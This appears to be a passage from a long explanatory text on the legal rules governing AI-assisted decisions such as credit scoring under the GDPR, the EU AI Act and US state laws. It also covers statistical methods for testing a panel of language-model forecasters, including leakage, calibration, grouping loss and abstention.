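The judgment did not set a percentage for "strongly". The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. A high rate of agreement between officers and the score isn't conclusive, because officers who work independently will also agree with an accurate score on most clear applications. Doubtful cases are better evidence. If officers refuse nearly every applicant whose score is just below the pass mark but whose accounts look healthy, the score is determining the outcome.

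A company that sells lenders the median estimate from a panel of models is in the same position as SCHUFA. If a bank writes the prompt and combines the answers itself, the bank produces the score, and the maker of the underlying model will usually be processing data on the bank's behalf. Article 22 protects only people, so it would cover a loan to a self-employed plumber but not one to a limited company.

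A second judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), entitles the person to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles applied to their data. Handing over a formula is not enough. The court suggested that it may help to show how different data would have changed the result. The bank can do this with language models, even though nobody can trace exactly how a model arrived at 6%. It can raise the income in the application, run the panel again several times and report how the estimate changes.

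### What the AI Act adds

Whether the EU's AI Act treats a system as high-risk depends mainly on what the system is for, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR depends on how much a human contributes. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness, screening job applicants, marking students and deciding who gets public benefits. A listed system is exempt if it does not materially influence decisions, for example because it only puts documents in order. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, such as those that estimate an individual's chance of default. Most advisory panels for these purposes are therefore covered.

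Three articles matter most here:

- *Article 14* requires designers to make human oversight possible. The person in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard it and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too readily.
- *Article 26* applies to the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. It must give oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also tell people that it is using the system on them, including when the system only assists with a decision.
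- *Article 27* requires some deployers to assess the impact on people's fundamental rights before first use. They must describe who may be affected, what could harm them, who will oversee the system and what happens if things go wrong. This covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and anyone using AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force a few days earlier, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until December 2027, the GDPR is the main European constraint on a lender's panel.

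Organisations that build their own panels from general chatbots may have more legal duties than they expect. Under Article 25, anyone who adapts a general-purpose system for a high-risk use becomes its *provider* and takes on the heavier duties that the Act places on developers. A bank that instructs three chatbots to score consumers would probably have to document the system, manage its risks and design the human oversight itself. To do so, it would need information that its suppliers may decline to give.

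### American rules on advice and automation

No general American statute resembles the AI Act, but several narrower rules apply.

Federal agencies must follow M-25-21, a memorandum the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It defines AI as *high-impact* when its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on, for example, someone's rights, safety or access to credit or employment. This applies whether or not a human oversees the decision. The agency must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight and offer the people affected a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, and a senior official can grant waivers. The requirements came too late to affect the termination letters in the humanities case, which were already going out the week the memorandum was issued. It is also debatable whether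 a humanities grant would count as high-impact.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it from February to June 2026, and replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The narrower replacement applies from 1 January 2027. It covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions, such as those on loans, jobs and housing, so a tool that only advises the person deciding can be covered. People who receive an unfavourable decision can get an explanation, correct wrong data and ask for human review. Because the law has changed repeatedly, an organisation should check the current text before building a procedure around it.

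California's 2026 law on dismissals targets employers who let AI alone decide to fire someone. Its effect will depend on how much a manager has to do before the decision no longer counts as the AI's. The law will change very little if the manager only has to sign the decision.

From January 2027, California's privacy regulations require businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions to give notice and, in many cases, a way to opt out. These duties do not apply if a person who knows how to interpret the output analyses it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Separate state rules, in force since October 2025, apply employment discrimination law even to software that only helps a human decide.

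| Rule | Does it cover advice to a human decision-maker? |
|---|---|
| US equal-credit law | Yes, the lender owes reasons however it decides |
| OCC framework | Yes, with a lower tier for assisted underwriting |
| GDPR Article 22 | Only if the decision-maker draws strongly on it |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Yes, with narrow exceptions |
| US federal agency memorandum | Yes, if it is a principal basis for the decision |
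| Colorado, from 2027 | Yes, if it materially influences the decision |
| California, dismissals | Aimed at decisions by AI alone |
| California, privacy | No, if the human meets the three conditions |

All of these rules apply to fully automated decisions within their fields. Calling an output "advisory" therefore removes few duties, and usually only when the output really is advisory.

### Does a named person control the decision?

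Most of these rules rely at some point on a human who can overrule the model. The evidence on how people use advice gives little reason for confidence that a named reviewer will know when to do so. Health workers in Kano accepted helpful and harmful recommendations at almost the same rate, and executives who consulted ChatGPT mostly moved towards its answers.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A loan officer with 90 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has five minutes for each. If a reporter asks why the bank refused a sound business a loan, the bank can point to the officer's signature.

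Officers cannot correct more errors than the number of recommendations they override. Suppose the panel makes the wrong recommendation on 100 of 1,000 applications and officers overrule it 20 times. Even if every override is right, 80 errors get through. The bank could describe this as human oversight of every loan, but that would be true only in the sense that a human saw each one.

Human reviewers are still useful. An officer or recruiter can listen to an explanation that the form leaves out, such as a hospital stay that led to missed payments. Someone who must sign may also refuse to use a system that seems unreliable, as managers did when they would not sign a chatbot's forecast. And a person can be questioned afterwards, which is how the plaintiffs in the humanities case learned what had happened.

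Whether the officer has real control depends on working conditions that a bank can change. Steptoe's account of the OCC framework mentions information, authority and a practical ability to intervene, which is close to California's definition. If an officer has to write a page to justify each override but can accept the panel's estimate with a click, the bank is encouraging agreement. Asking for a short reason in both cases, or for the officer's own estimate before the panel's appears, would remove that pressure. If the bank can't give officers enough time, it should describe the process as automated and meet the duties that follow.

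The OCC used AI to help prepare its framework and says that a human "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content. It does not name that person or describe the checks. This hardly matters for an advisory document, since the agency as a whole stands behind it, but a borrower refused a loan after a similar review would need those details.

### Who answers for a wrong output

The organisation that deploys an AI system is nearly always the first to answer to the person affected. A lender must give reasons for refusing credit, and under the GDPR the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is the main target for a claim. Blaming the software rarely works. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about refunds, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Legal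 500 predicts that American examiners will likewise treat a chatbot's false statements about fees or rates as the bank's compliance problem.

Holding the organisation responsible seems the right starting point. It chose the model, decided what to use it for and gains from the savings. An applicant has no contract with the model's maker and usually can't find out which model the organisation used.

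A supplier can share the responsibility if it broke its contract, for example by changing a model without the promised notice. It can also do so if it is a provider under the AI Act or, like SCHUFA, produces a score that others follow. In the United States, the claims against Workday test whether a supplier can be liable for discrimination in its customers' hiring. The EU's new product liability rules treat software as a product and apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. They allow claims for injury, damaged property and lost data, so they might help a patient harmed by faulty diagnostic software but would not help someone wrongly refused a loan.

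Suppliers' standard terms often limit their liability, so a bank that expects to recover its losses needs to negotiate before it signs. Recovery is harder with a panel of models. If three models each slightly underestimated the risk and the bank used the median, no single supplier caused the loss, and the bank itself chose to combine the models.

Individuals seldom pay customers for mistakes made in the course of their job, because the employer is normally liable. They may still lose a job or, in medicine, a licence. The 2011 bank guidance divided responsibility inside the organisation more carefully than most current rules do. A model's *owner* in the business answers for its use and performance, control staff can restrict it, and the board is ultimately responsible. Applied to the loan panel, that would mean asking who could have prevented each kind of error:

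| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| A supplier changed its model without the agreed notice | The supplier |
| Nobody tested the panel on the bank's own borrowers | The panel's owner and the validators |
| Validators found a fault but had no power to stop the panel | The board and senior managers |
| Officers had five minutes per file | The managers who set the workload |
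| An officer ignored accounts that contradicted the estimate | The officer |

The bank is accountable to the applicant in all five rows, but the officer is at fault only in the last. If the bank disciplines the officer in the other four, it punishes the person least able to fix the problem and leaves the panel unchanged.

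## How to test a panel of models before relying on it

Bank regulators expect lenders to validate their models, but any organisation can test a panel before relying on it. Consider an invented example. A pump manufacturer buys parts from small engineering firms, some of which go out of business before they deliver. The manufacturer wants three language models to read each prospective supplier's file and estimate the chance that the supplier will fail within a year. Its buyers would see the median estimate before approving or refusing the supplier. The manufacturer could test the panel in five stages:

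1. Define the decision, the cost of each mistake and the baselines that the panel must beat.
2. Run the panel on past suppliers whose fate the manufacturer already knows.
3. Record the panel's estimates for new suppliers without showing them to the buyers.
4. Let the buyers use the panel for a limited set of contracts.
5. Monitor the results, and stop under conditions that managers have set in advance.

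### What a wrong decision costs

"Failure" needs a definition that anyone can check, such as entering insolvency within twelve months of the contract date. Public registers record insolvencies among the suppliers that the buyers refused as well as those they approved, so this definition also reveals wrong refusals. (Losing the contract might itself push a small supplier into insolvency, which would make some refusals look wiser than they were.)

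Suppose that approving a supplier that fails costs £1 million in halted production, and that refusing a sound one costs £250,000 because the alternative charges more. If p is the chance of success, approving has an expected cost of (1 − p) × £1 million and refusing has an expected cost of p × £250,000. Approving is cheaper when:

p > 1,000,000 / (1,000,000 + 250,000) = 0.8

The buyers should therefore approve only suppliers with more than an 80% chance of success. If the panel gives a supplier 85%, the right choice depends on how often such suppliers really succeed:

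| Suppliers given 85% that really succeed | Expected cost of approving | Expected cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | £150,000 | £212,500 |
| 75% | £250,000 | £187,500 |

In the second row, the manufacturer loses an average of £62,500 each time it follows the panel. This can happen even if the panel ranks the suppliers perfectly, because the buyers act on the number, not the ranking.

The manufacturer should ask the models for probabilities and work out the costs itself. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *DeLLMa* that asking a language model directly for a decision under uncertainty can work poorly, especially when there are many options. Their procedure has the model forecast the unknowns, then values the possible outcomes against the user's goal and picks the option with the highest expected value. It was up to 40% more accurate than other prompting methods on farming and investment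 choices. A manager can also see whether a bad recommendation came from the forecast or from the values assigned to the outcomes.

Four baselines are worth including here: approving every supplier, the buyers' current judgement, a credit agency's score and the best single model.

### Faults in tests on past cases

A *backtest* is the quickest way to get results. The manufacturer gives the panel the files of 100 past suppliers as they stood on the contract date and compares the estimates with what happened. The main danger is *data leakage*, where a model has access, through training or search, to the answers it is being tested on. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how leakage and other faults can make a forecasting system look better than it is.

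A model's training data may include reports of a supplier's collapse. Developers publish a cutoff date for that data, but Paleka and colleagues treat it as a guideline rather than a guarantee. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o normally answered as though its training data ended in October 2023. When a prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it gave the date of a 15 November meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. The date may have been a guess, since the press had reported in October that a meeting was planned. Testing the model only on suppliers whose outcomes came after its release avoids the problem, and leaving a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff reduces it.

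Date-limited web searches can also reveal answers, because websites update old pages without changing their dates. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to the months before the announcement. One result, dated January 2024, mentioned the prize. Companies also revise their accounts. Enron restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer contain the original figures. The manufacturer should therefore use the accounts that each supplier had filed by the contract date.

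The choice of cases can give answers away even if the files are clean. Suppose someone in 2025 tests a model on whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the tester could already know the answer only if it was "no". Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of one set of forecasting questions and at least 10% of another. The choice of cases can also introduce *survivorship bias*. Newspapers write less about a company after it closes, so questions based on later news tend to leave it out. The manufacturer's purchasing system may likewise have dropped suppliers that failed, so the manufacturer should draw cases from every contract signed in a given period, not from its current list of suppliers.

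A panel can also test well by luck. If the manufacturer tries 30 combinations of models and prompts on suppliers from one prosperous year, a combination that underestimates every risk may score best. *The New Quant* (2025), a survey of language models in finance, recommends testing on successive periods. Here, the manufacturer would choose the combination using one year's contracts and test it on the next year's. It is hard to do this and also avoid leakage, because a model released this year may have been trained on text about outcomes from all the earlier years.

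### A little leakage goes a long way

A model does not have to remember an outcome clearly for leakage to distort its score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe a leaked forecast as a mixture of the honest forecast and the outcome:

Leaked forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

If a model gives weight w to leaked information about an outcome, and the rest to the estimate it would have made without the leak, its Brier score falls by a fraction w(2 − w). Suppose that without the leak it would have given a supplier that later failed an 80% chance of success, which scores 0.8² = 0.64. With w = 0.5, the model estimates 40% and scores 0.16. This drop of 0.48 is 75% of the improvement that complete knowledge of the outcome would produce.

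The effect is largest when an outcome was surprising and the training data covered it well. For the manufacturer, an example would be a respected supplier whose sudden collapse made the news, which is also the kind of case where a good warning would be most useful.

A common check for leakage compares a model's performance on events before its training cutoff with its performance on later ones. Zhang and Stadie show that this check does not work. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs, so the answers could not have been in the training data. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, because their training data legitimately contained more information about the months near the cutoff. They propose better methods, such as comparing the model with an older one trained before the outcomes were known, but 100 suppliers would probably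 be too few for these methods to measure much.

A careful backtest takes a lot of work, as *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, October 2026) shows. Wang and colleagues tested eight models on 287 questions, with 1 July 2026 as the forecast date. The models could search the live web and about 20 million news pages captured before that date. A separate model, which saw neither the questions nor the answers, checked when each web page's content had become public and withheld 16% of pages for containing later information. Searching the news archive alone produced about four fifths of the total improvement from search, so leaks through the web can explain little of that improvement.

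This backtest still has faults. All the questions share one forecast date, and the people and programs that wrote some of them could see the outcomes. Wang and colleagues warn that a good result on their test is not evidence that a system is suitable for high-stakes use.

### What 100 past suppliers can show

Suppose that 15 of the manufacturer's 100 past suppliers failed, and that the backtest gives these results:

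| | Failing suppliers approved | Sound suppliers refused | Right decisions | Cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 15 | 0 | 85 | £15.00 million |
| Buyers | 7 | 16 | 77 | £11.00 million |
| Panel | 6 | 9 | 85 | £8.25 million |

The panel is no more accurate than approving everyone, but its mistakes cost little more than half as much. Accuracy is a poor basis for this decision because it counts a £1 million mistake and a £250,000 mistake equally. The Brier score also improves little when a forecaster predicts rare failures well. Paleka and colleagues point out that perfectly predicting events that have a 5% chance improves a forecaster's score on those questions by only 0.0475, less than half of what they could gain by moderately improving on coin-toss questions.

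The 95% margin of error for 85% accuracy on 100 cases is 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15/100), or about 7 percentage points. The panel and the buyers judged the same 100 suppliers, so the manufacturer can make a *paired comparison*, which uses only the cases where they differed. If they differed on 12 and the panel was right on 10 of those, the margin of error for the panel's 8-point lead is 6.6 points, so its advantage is probably between 1 and 15 points. If they had judged separate sets of 100 suppliers, the margin would be about 11 points, and the lead could easily be luck.

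The manufacturer has fairly good evidence that the panel makes fewer mistakes than the buyers, but weak evidence that it saves money. Suppose that three of those 12 suppliers failed, and that the panel was right about two of them. The panel would then have saved £2.75 million compared with the buyers, with a margin of error of about £3.7 million either way. The margin is wide because much of the total depends on those three suppliers.

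Checking calibration near the threshold takes even more cases. If 20 suppliers received estimates of about 85% and 15 of them succeeded, the observed rate would be 75% with a margin of 19 points, which is consistent with both rows of the earlier cost table. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 290 suppliers with estimates in that range. Measuring accuracy doesn't replace this check. In Wang and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5.5 was nearly as accurate as GPT-6 Astra, but its probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 11 points on average, compared with 6 for Astra. With an error of 11 points, a supplier with a 74% chance of success could receive an estimate of 85%.

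Some mistakes are serious enough that even one matters, such as giving 95% to a supplier whose file shows that creditors are already taking it to court. If the panel makes no such mistake in 300 independent cases, the true rate could still be about 1%, because a panel with that rate would get through 300 cases without one about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049). This calculation depends on the cases being independent. If 100 of the 300 suppliers are foundries that depend on the same customer, they provide much less evidence than 100 unrelated firms would.

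### Recording answers without using them

The next stage is a prospective test, which avoids leakage, as the Kickstarter tournament did. For each new supplier, the manufacturer records the date, the prompt, the version of each model and every estimate. The buyers write down their own estimates and decide without seeing the panel's, so that their decisions remain an independent baseline.

This test is slow. At ten contracts a month, the manufacturer needs ten months to reach 100 suppliers and another twelve to learn what happened to the last of them. By then, developers may have replaced the models, as with the bank's loan panel. Missed deliveries could give an earlier indication if past records show that they predict insolvency. The manufacturer could also use a large backtest to reject bad panels quickly, then use the slow test only on one or two of the rest.

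### Groups that an average hides

A panel can be well calibrated overall and still mislead the buyers about particular suppliers. *Beyond calibration* (2022) illustrates the problem with cancer risk. Among the people a calibrated model puts at 60% risk, some groups may have a much higher risk than others.

Suppose the panel gives 100 suppliers an 85% chance of success, and 85 succeed:

| | Suppliers | Succeed | Cost of approving all | Cost of refusing all |
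|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established firms | 60 | 57 (95%) | £3 million | £14.25 million |
| New firms | 40 | 28 (70%) | £12 million | £7 million |
| Together | 100 | 85 (85%) | £15 million | £21.25 million |

The manufacturer would approve all 100, although refusing the new firms would save £5 million. The error in the 85% estimate is called *grouping loss*. Measured by the Brier score, it is the variance of the true success rates around 85%, which here is 0.6 × 0.10² + 0.4 × 0.15² = 0.015. A calibration check would not detect it, because the average calibration error is zero.

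The groups are easy to find if someone thinks to compare new firms with established ones. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) also searches for groups that nobody has thought of. It uses a decision tree to repeatedly split the questions by the model's internal representation of them, to find groups in which the model's stated confidence is consistently too high or too low. The manufacturer cannot access a commercial model's internal representations, but it could run a similar search on suppliers' age, size, industry and country.

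*Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models* (Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, describes another method. It estimates both the grouping loss and how much worse the resulting decisions are than the best possible ones. Melo and colleagues found substantial grouping loss when language models answered questions, though less in larger models. Their system identifies the predictions most likely to lead to a bad decision and sends them to a stronger model. It achieved higher accuracy at lower cost than competing methods. The manufacturer could send such predictions to an experienced buyer instead.

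These methods can miss groups. The estimator in *Beyond calibration* gives only a lower bound on the hidden error, so some groups may have a problem even when the figure is low. The methods can also produce false alarms, because a search through enough groups will find some that look bad by chance. A group found in one set of cases therefore needs checking in another. With 40 new firms, though, the margin of error around a 70% success rate is 14 points.

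### Agreement is not confidence

Buyers may be tempted to trust the panel whenever its members agree, but models that share mistakes can be unanimously wrong. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, gives a formula for how often an entire panel will agree on a wrong answer. On a yes/no question there is only one wrong answer, so models that are wrong always agree. For three models that are each right 80% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.5, the formula gives:

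0.20 × 0.60 × 0.73 = 0.088

The first model is wrong 20% of the time. When it is wrong, the second is also wrong 60% of the time, and when both are wrong, the third is also wrong 73% of the time. All three are therefore wrong on 8.8% of questions, compared with 0.8% if their errors were independent. They give the same answer on 76% of questions, and that answer is wrong about 12% of the time.

How often all the models make the same mistake varies by subject. In Liu's experiments, the whole panel gave the same wrong answer on none of the 60 competition mathematics questions, 3% of graduate science questions and 14% of questions in a broad test of knowledge. Liu calls this rate the *shared-error floor*, because no rule based only on agreement can detect these mistakes.

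Searching for more evidence may not help if the sources make the same mistake as the models. Wang and colleagues asked models whether Disney's live-action *Moana* would take more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend. The models gave this a 72% to 99% chance, with or without search, and published forecasts were also well above that figure. The film took $43.1 million. Models that found lower forecasts treated them as unlikely extremes, but even these were too high.

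### Letting a panel abstain

A panel can still use disagreement as a reason not to answer. Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles*, set a minimum number of matching votes, below which the panel abstains. They measure the result in three ways. Suppose a panel considers 100 suppliers, gives a verdict on 60 and is right about 54:

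- *Yield*, the share of cases that the panel answers, is 60%.
- *Trust*, the share of its answers that are right, is 90%.
- *Accuracy*, the share of all cases that it answers correctly, is 54%.

Requiring more votes to accept an answer can never increase the share of questions answered or the share of all questions answered correctly, but it often increases the share of accepted answers that are right. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues had repeated runs of a small Llama 3 model extract facts from 500 heart patients' reports. For the severity of a leaking heart valve, one run was right 70% of the time. With the strictest voting rules, 93% of the accepted answers were right. But an attractive wrong answer can still win the vote, as in the benchmark on Colombian law. It is also easier to check a fact extracted from a report than a prediction about a supplier's future.

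*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) applies abstention to forecasting which of two versions of something, such as a web page, will do better in a trial with customers. Its panel of 20 votes was unanimous on 27.8% of the cases used to set the rule and 30.3% of new ones, so the share of cases it would answer was stable. But agreement was weak evidence of being right. When panels of three votes were unanimous, their predictions matched the actual results only slightly better than chance, scoring about 0.2 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

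High trust can also make the panel look more useful than it is. The panel abstains on 40 suppliers, probably the hardest to judge, and the buyers decide on those instead. If the buyers are right about 26 of them, the whole process makes 54 + 26 = 80 right decisions, only three more than the buyers made alone. The manufacturer should compare that total with its baselines, not the panel's 90% accuracy on the other 60 suppliers.

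Disagreement between the models doesn't always justify the cost of a review. For the manufacturer, choosing the wrong side of the 80% threshold costs £1.25 million multiplied by the difference between the true probability and 80%. If the models estimate 79%, 80% and 82% and are roughly right, either choice costs about the same. There is a better reason to ask a buyer to review the case if the estimates are 60%, 82% and 95%. The same is true if the supplier is unlike any in the test, even if all three models agree.

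*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) proposes a more demanding check for medical questions. Its system examines how the models came to agree and whether their reasons support one another, then looks for evidence against the shared answer. It answers only if it can keep the error rate below a set limit. Such guarantees usually assume that future questions resemble the ones used to set the limit.

### Limited use and reasons to stop

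Once the panel has done well on new suppliers, the buyers could start using it for parts that a second supplier also makes. A supplier's failure costs less for these parts, so the threshold for approval has to fall. If a failure costs £250,000, the same as a wrong refusal, the buyers should approve any supplier with more than a 50% chance of success.

This stage tests whether seeing the estimates improves the buyers' decisions. The manufacturer could show the panel's estimate for a random half of the contracts and hide it for the rest. If the panel is accurate but buyers make no better decisions when they see its estimates, they may be ignoring good estimates or following bad ones.

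Managers should choose the conditions for stopping before they see any results, because it is easy to explain away a bad quarter afterwards. They might pause the panel if:

- 12 or more of the next 80 approved suppliers fail, when the panel's average estimate of their risk was 8%
- it makes a serious mistake, such as overlooking court action in a supplier's file
- a developer changes one of the models, until the new panel has passed its own test
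- the buyers want to use it for a country or type of part that was not in the tests.

The limit of 12 is based on the expected number of failures, which is 80 × 0.08 = 6.4. If the estimates are right and failures are independent, 12 or more would occur by chance only about 2.5% of the time. But if the true risk has doubled to 16%, there would still be fewer than 12 failures about a third of the time. A lower limit would catch more problems and cause more false alarms. In a recession many suppliers may fail together, and the manufacturer would have good reason to pause even if the panel's rankings were still sound.

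### Decisions with no comparable past

The procedure depends on having many similar decisions. Suppose the manufacturer is considering closing its own foundry and buying all its castings from a new plant in a country where it has never bought anything. It will make this decision only once. If the panel gives the plant an 85% chance of success, the manufacturer has no similar cases against which to check that figure. The result won't show whether the estimate was right either, since a plant with an 85% chance of success can still fail.

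The panel's record on other questions is some evidence, but skill varies widely by subject. Wang and colleagues' models averaged 63.2 on health questions and 49.1 on culture questions, on an index where always answering 50% scores 50. A board has no record of such decisions either, so it can't assume from this that its own estimate is better, but it has reason not to rely on either estimate alone.

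Breaking the question into parts can help, because some parts may have comparable cases. Suppose the plant needs a permit, a loan and working furnaces, and each has a 90% chance of being ready on time. If the three are independent, the chance that all will be ready on time is 0.9³, or about 73%, which is below the 80% threshold if the same relative costs apply. If the same problem would delay all three, the chance could be as high as 90%, above the threshold. DeLLMa assumes independence for simplicity, but that assumption would decide the result here, so the manufacturer should find out whether, for example, the bank will lend before the permit arrives.

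A panel can also identify risks that managers have missed. Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, note that there may be little or no past data on errors in critical tasks. One of their examples is a surgical patient who once received bleomycin, a cancer drug that can leave the lungs permanently sensitive to high levels of oxygen. Anaesthetists routinely give extra oxygen, so overlooking a single old entry in the records can be fatal. If every model leaves that entry out of its summary, their agreement will not reveal the omission, so someone has to check the original records.

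For this purpose, the manufacturer should collect every risk that any model suggests, not just those that most mention. An engineer or lawyer can then check each one against the plant's documents, which doesn't require the models to have a good forecasting record. If only one model suggests that the plant may be unable to get spare parts for its furnaces, and the check confirms it, the panel has been useful even if its 85% estimate was uninformative.

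The manufacturer may also be able to make the decision less final. It could keep its foundry open for a year and order a tenth of its castings from the new plant. That would cost more than switching immediately, but the manufacturer could judge actual deliveries before closing the foundry.
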